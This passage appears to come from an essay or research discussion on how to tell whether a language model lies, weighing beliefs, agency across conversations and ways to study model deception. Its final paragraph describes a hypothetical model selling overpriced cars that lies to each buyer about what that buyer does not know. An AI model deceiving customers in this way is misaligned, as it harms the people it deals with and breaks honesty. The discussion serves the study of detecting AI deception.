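Whether a model has lied depends on what holds the belief. Suppose Gemini says it is Gemini in one conversation and Qwen in another. It has lied only if whatever believed it was Gemini in the first conversation still believes that in the second. If each conversation is a separate agent, both may be honest, though one is mistaken about what it is.

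With people and animals, we usually know enough about either beliefs or desires to work out the other from what they do. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may have tricked its owner into thinking it needed the toilet, or may have learned only that whining opens doors. We know roughly what dogs want, so we can learn more by seeing whether the dog changes its approach when the owner looks sceptical. Smith and colleagues argue that we lack this advantage with language models. Nobody is sure what drives they have, if any, and their beliefs change easily with the context. And a model that only chats can contradict what it says only by saying something else.

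One suggestion is that coding agents and other models that act may be better to study. Another option is to keep the character the same and change the listener. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a model that has to sell cars for more than they are worth. One buyer knows a car's mileage but not its age, and another knows its age but not its mileage. A dishonest dealer will lie to the first about the age and to the second about the mileage. Neither conversation would reveal this pattern on its own, and we wouldn't expect a model that was merely making things up to fit its false statements to what each buyer didn't know.
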